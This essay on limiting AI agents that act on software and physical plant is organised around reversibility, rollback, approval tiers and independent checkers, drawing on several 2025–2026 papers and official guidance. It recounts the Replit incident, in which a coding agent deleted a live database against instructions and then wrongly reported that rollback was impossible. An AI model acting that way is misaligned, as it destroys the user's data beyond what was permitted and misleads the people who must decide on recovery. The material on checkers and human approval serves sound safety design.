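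### How an agent acts

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's water supply, and the tank on the roof is running low. The agent works in a loop:

1. Software reads the tank level and the state of the pumps, and passes them to the model as text.
2. The model produces a command, such as one to start pump 2.
3. A tool layer, which is ordinary software between the model and the equipment, executes the command or refuses it.
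4. The result goes back to the model, which chooses its next command.

The model's output has no effect until the tool layer executes it, so designers can set limits there that hold whatever the model writes. If the tool layer has no command for opening a drain valve, the agent can't open it. Telling the model not to open the valve is weaker protection, because the model may not follow the instruction.

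*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for automating software security, because a mistake that people can undo is only a setback. The criterion also lets people save their attention for the few decisions that could do lasting damage.

### Repairs that the agent can undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. STRATUS measures how bad a failure is with a severity score:

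$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. STRATUS records the state of the system, then runs a repair of up to 20 commands. It keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before. Otherwise it reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one of the team's examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, which raises the score from 15 to 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, and the score returns to 15. In another example, moving programs off a failing machine first raises the score from 12 to 18, then lowers it to 9. A rule against any step that made things worse would have blocked this second repair, which succeeded.

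The tool layer refuses commands that cannot be undone, or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. On two sets of test failures, the system's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the ability to undo a failed attempt and try another.

They also prove that the score never ends up above its starting value, but the proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects outside the system. The proof also leaves out what happens to users before the undo. If the service dispatches ambulances, someone could die during a few minutes at a score of 30. Some harms don't affect the score at all. For example, an agent might accidentally publish patients'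 records without triggering an alert.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

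Ghanem points out that the data was restored from a snapshot that Replit's platform had kept. The agent could not undo its own command, so the data was recoverable only because a copy had survived. Replit later began separating test data from live data automatically, improved its rollback, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The agent's mistake about the rollback was less dangerous than wrongly reporting a working backup, which could persuade somebody to approve a deletion that nobody could reverse. People therefore need to test the backup themselves before relying on it. Even a good snapshot restores only what existed when the platform took it, and it can't recall an email that the application has already sent.

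### A reversal script for every countermeasure

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a security system that looks for intruders who move between an organisation's computers with stolen passwords. It sorts its actions into three groups:

| Action | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching logs | The system |
| Reversible | Quarantining an inbox | The system, after a second agent has checked the evidence |
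| Irreversible | Disconnecting a computer or part of the network | A human analyst |

For every action it proposes, the system has to write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. It also tries each countermeasure on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that other computers use to find addresses.

The team tested the system on the last eight days of a public record of network traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which includes a staged attack. About 91% of the events the system flagged were attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to show the analyst a recommendation, and the language model spent 60% of that time writing the explanation. The paper's abstract includes human approval in the 6.3 seconds, but the measurements stop before the analyst responds.

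Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the reversal scripts or the simulated network. The trained part of the system could only look things up and give a verdict, so the results are evidence that the system detects attacks, but not that it can safely undo its responses. The paper also contradicts itself about approval, since one passage lets reversible countermeasures run without it and another requires a person's consent for every configuration change.

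The labels in *SENTINEL-RL* are also debatable. It classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although a technician can reconnect it. Ghanem, by contrast, would let an agent isolate a live server automatically if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. *SENTINEL-RL* classes ending a user's session as reversible, presumably because the user can log in again. But if the user is an engineer halfway through draining a tank, the pump may keep running while she logs back in.

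### Four more criteria

Reversibility alone can't settle these cases, which is why Ghanem combines it with four other criteria: how bad a mistake would be, how quickly somebody has to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent's information. Together they set the most freedom an agent may have:

| Most freedom allowed | Main conditions | Example |
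|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Fast automatic undo, minor consequences, a good independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate alerts |
| Acts within limits that a person set beforehand | Easily undone or independently checked, and too urgent for review | Blocking a network address for a limited time |
| Acts after approval | Serious or hard to undo, with enough time for review | Changing the code that handles logins |
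| Only advises | No good check, and either serious consequences or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd readings from a control system |

People always decide whether to change the limits on what an agent may do. Otherwise, the agent could expand its own authority with a command that looks easy to reverse.

The conditions for acting within limits require either easy reversal or a good check. Read literally, they would let an agent take an urgent irreversible step if a checking program approved it, but Ghanem says elsewhere that everything within the limits must be reversible. Under that stricter reading, the agent can't take an irreversible action that is too urgent for review. This works for most office software. If a transformer room is on fire, however, a person or another system still has to release the fire-suppression gas, so the owner needs a conventional fire system that doesn't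 depend on the agent.

Ghanem's paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment. Ghanem excludes systems that control physical equipment because their effects often can't be reversed.

### Looking before changing anything

An agent often doesn't know enough to tell whether a command is safe. Suppose a database runs on three servers, only one of which, the primary, accepts changes, and the primary stops responding. If it has crashed, the agent should promote another server to primary. If it is healthy and only the network connection has failed, promoting another server creates two primaries that accept conflicting changes, and engineers may be unable to merge those changes afterwards.

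He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, put a checker made of ordinary code between the agents and the database. It separates probes, which only read information, from commands that change something. It also keeps a set *S* of the explanations that the evidence hasn't ruled out, and permits a change *a* only if the change is safe under all of them:

$$a \in \bigcap_{s \in S} A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

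Here $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of changes that are safe if explanation *s* is true. If no change qualifies, the checker sends a probe or hands the problem to a person. In the database example, it would query the primary through a separate management connection and check the record of which server is in charge.

The checker counts independent sources of evidence, not the number of agents that agree. To tolerate two faulty sources, it needs three before it rules out an explanation. Five agents that all cite the same dead connection count as one source. When He and Yu replaced the checker with a simple majority vote among simulated agents, the agents took unsafe actions in 6 of 31 cases.

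Without the probes, the system missed repairs that were safe to make. In a pilot with 40 cases, an early version without them allowed no unsafe action but fixed none of the 19 failures that had a safe repair. He and Yu then wrote 36 new cases, nine of them repairable. When real language models proposed the actions, the system repaired all nine with the probes and four without them.

They later ran those cases five times with each of three groups of models. The 465 runs that met the design's assumptions produced no unsafe actions. A single model completed 43 of 45 possible repairs, while each group of five completed all 45, at more than two and a half times the cost.

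In the other 75 runs, He and Yu deliberately broke an assumption, for example by giving the checker a wrong safety rule or sensor location. The checker allowed unsafe actions in 47 of them. An operator can't know in advance whether the next incident will break an assumption, so the perfect score applies only as far as the rules are correct. The two researchers also wrote all the test cases.

In a further experiment, a mistake in the rules stayed hidden because the model happened to be cautious. The rules wrongly permitted a harmful action, but in 20 runs the model never supplied the complete argument for it. He and Yu then added code that filled in steps the model had left out. Successful repairs rose from 60 to 80 out of 80, but the checker also approved the harmful action all 20 times.

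Probing also takes time. On a real database, replacing the primary took 57 to 67 seconds under the agents' supervision and about 10 seconds with the database's own automatic procedure. Most websites could tolerate the longer delay, but a power grid might not, since the Spanish grid collapsed in 24 seconds.

He and Yu require each probe to be read-only and to put little load on the system. This is wise, because even contacting industrial equipment over a network can disturb it. A US government guide to industrial security describes a nine-foot robotic arm that swung 180 degrees during a routine network scan.

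### The same command on a full tank and an empty one

A fixed label of "reversible" doesn't account for the state of the system when the command arrives. Suppose the hospital's tank holds 12 cubic metres and the wards use 6 an hour. Restarting a stopped pump takes 15 minutes, because a technician has to fill it with water first. If the agent stops the pump when the tank is full, the hospital has two hours of water, which is plenty of time to correct a mistake. If only 1 cubic metre is left, the wards run out of water after ten minutes, five minutes before the pump can be running again.

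He and Yu address part of this problem by checking the conditions again when a command executes. In one test, a burst of disk activity justified a repair but ended before the command ran. The unneeded repair still went ahead when agents could choose whether to request a second check, but the database blocked it when the check was compulsory.

For the hospital, the tool layer should calculate the time margin. If staff may need 15 minutes to notice a mistake and another 15 to restart the pump, the pump shouldn't stop when the tank holds less than 3 cubic metres. Engineers can build that limit as an interlock, which works even if the agent has labelled the command wrongly.

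### Reversible steps that add up

Suppose the hospital has two pumps and a bypass pipe from the street. In March an agent takes pump 1 out of service to save energy. In April it closes the bypass to correct a pressure reading, and in May it silences a low-level alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. Each step would take only one command to undo. Then pump 2 fails one night, and nobody undoes any of them before the tank is empty.

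STRATUS evaluates a repair of up to 20 commands as a whole, so it can catch a harmful combination within one repair. It would probably miss three changes made weeks apart, because none of them produces an alert until pump 2 fails. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time, which prevents agents from interfering with each other but would slow down a large site.

A limit on the total effect works better. In an example from He and Yu, a pool has room for ten units, and three are in use. Two agents each ask for four more at the same time. Either request alone would bring the total to seven, but both would bring it to eleven. The database accepts one, makes the other agent check again, and then refuses its request. The hospital could similarly require two working sources of water at all times and test every command against that requirement, though this would protect only against combinations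 that somebody has thought of.

Rare mistakes also accumulate. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give the standard formula for the chance that at least one of *N* independent actions causes an irreversible loss, if each does so with probability *p*:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one such loss. The pumps were a different problem, because no single step was a mistake of that kind. The formula assumes that losses occur independently, but copies of one model may repeat the same error, which would tend to cluster the losses.

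Shu and Wei conclude that AI systems should have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources, including energy controls. They offer a theorem that people stay in charge under these restrictions, but it follows almost directly from its conditions, and they don't test it. Their rule would avoid many arguments about how to label commands, but it would also forbid useful commands that are easy to reverse, such as turning down a power station's spare cooling fan.

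### What a rollback leaves behind

If an agent opens the tank's drain valve by mistake and a rollback closes it three minutes later, the software returns to its earlier state, but at 20 litres per second the tank has lost 3.6 cubic metres of water, perhaps into the electrical room below. A rollback can also turn off a burner that has overheated a boiler, but it can't repair the warped metal.

Chen and colleagues note that some operations need a compensating action because the earlier state can't be restored. For example, refilling the tank replaces the water but doesn't dry the electrical room. For harms like these, the plant needs protection that acts before the damage, such as a valve that can open only partway or a fallback controller like those in cooling plants.

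Even repeating a command can be dangerous. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add five litres of chlorine to the tank, and the reply gets lost. If the agent sends the command again, the tank may receive ten litres. He and Yu would forbid an automatic retry unless the equipment can recognise a duplicate. The system would mark the result as unknown and block conflicting commands until somebody finds out what happened. This protects the patients from a double dose, but it could leave the water untreated for hours. Where possible, designers should use commands that are safe to repeat, such as "close the valve".

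### Who decides what is reversible

An agent that misjudges a command's effects may also mislabel the command, so the label shouldn't come from the agent. In He and Yu's design, people classify each type of command in advance, and the checker blocks any unclassified type. STRATUS relies on rules in its tool layer, which Chen and colleagues admit may miss some destructive commands. *SENTINEL-RL* classifies its actions beforehand, but the agent writes the reversal scripts. An agent that misunderstood an action could easily write a script that fails to reverse it, so engineers should run each script on a copy of the system before trusting it.

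A second model can check the first, but the two may share blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. If a checker misses 50% of the agent's wrong labels but only 10% of those from other sources, the ratio is 5. Buying the two models from different companies may not help much, because companies train on much of the same public data. Ghanem prefers checks that don't use a language model, such as a program that compares the command with a fixed list.

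### When people approve everything

If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, one person spends almost seven hours a day on approvals. If one request in 500 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about every two and a half days. After hundreds of sensible requests, many people would start approving them without checking. Ghanem cites research showing that people watch automation less closely when it is usually right.

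Ghanem's main remedy is to ask for approval less often. A person sets limits in advance, the agent acts freely within them, and the person later reviews a sample of its actions. Ghanem expects this to catch more mistakes than approving every action at high volume, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. It can only work for reversible actions, because finding a mistake the next day doesn't help if the building has already flooded. Irreversible actions still need individual approval, which is a good reason to design systems that rarely need such actions.

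For those approvals, Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and managers to insert deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. If the agent is known to make errors, a reviewer who never rejects anything probably isn't checking its recommendations. If a decision is needed faster than a competent person can make it, an approval button only makes the system look supervised.

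### Official advice for physical plant

Operational technology consists of the computers and networks that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies tell operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

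The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that people remain responsible for safety. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI rather than giving the AI permanent access to the network.

The agencies' advice is stricter than sorting commands by reversibility. An agent might class stopping a staircase's smoke-control fan as reversible because one command restarts it, but under the advice a language model shouldn't decide whether to stop the fan.

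The hospital could still use an agent under this advice. The agent would read a copy of the tank's data and recommend that a technician start pump 2, but it would have no connection that let it start the pump itself. Waiting for the technician matters little when the tank holds two hours of water, but the hospital needs a float switch to start the pump automatically when only ten minutes' worth is left.
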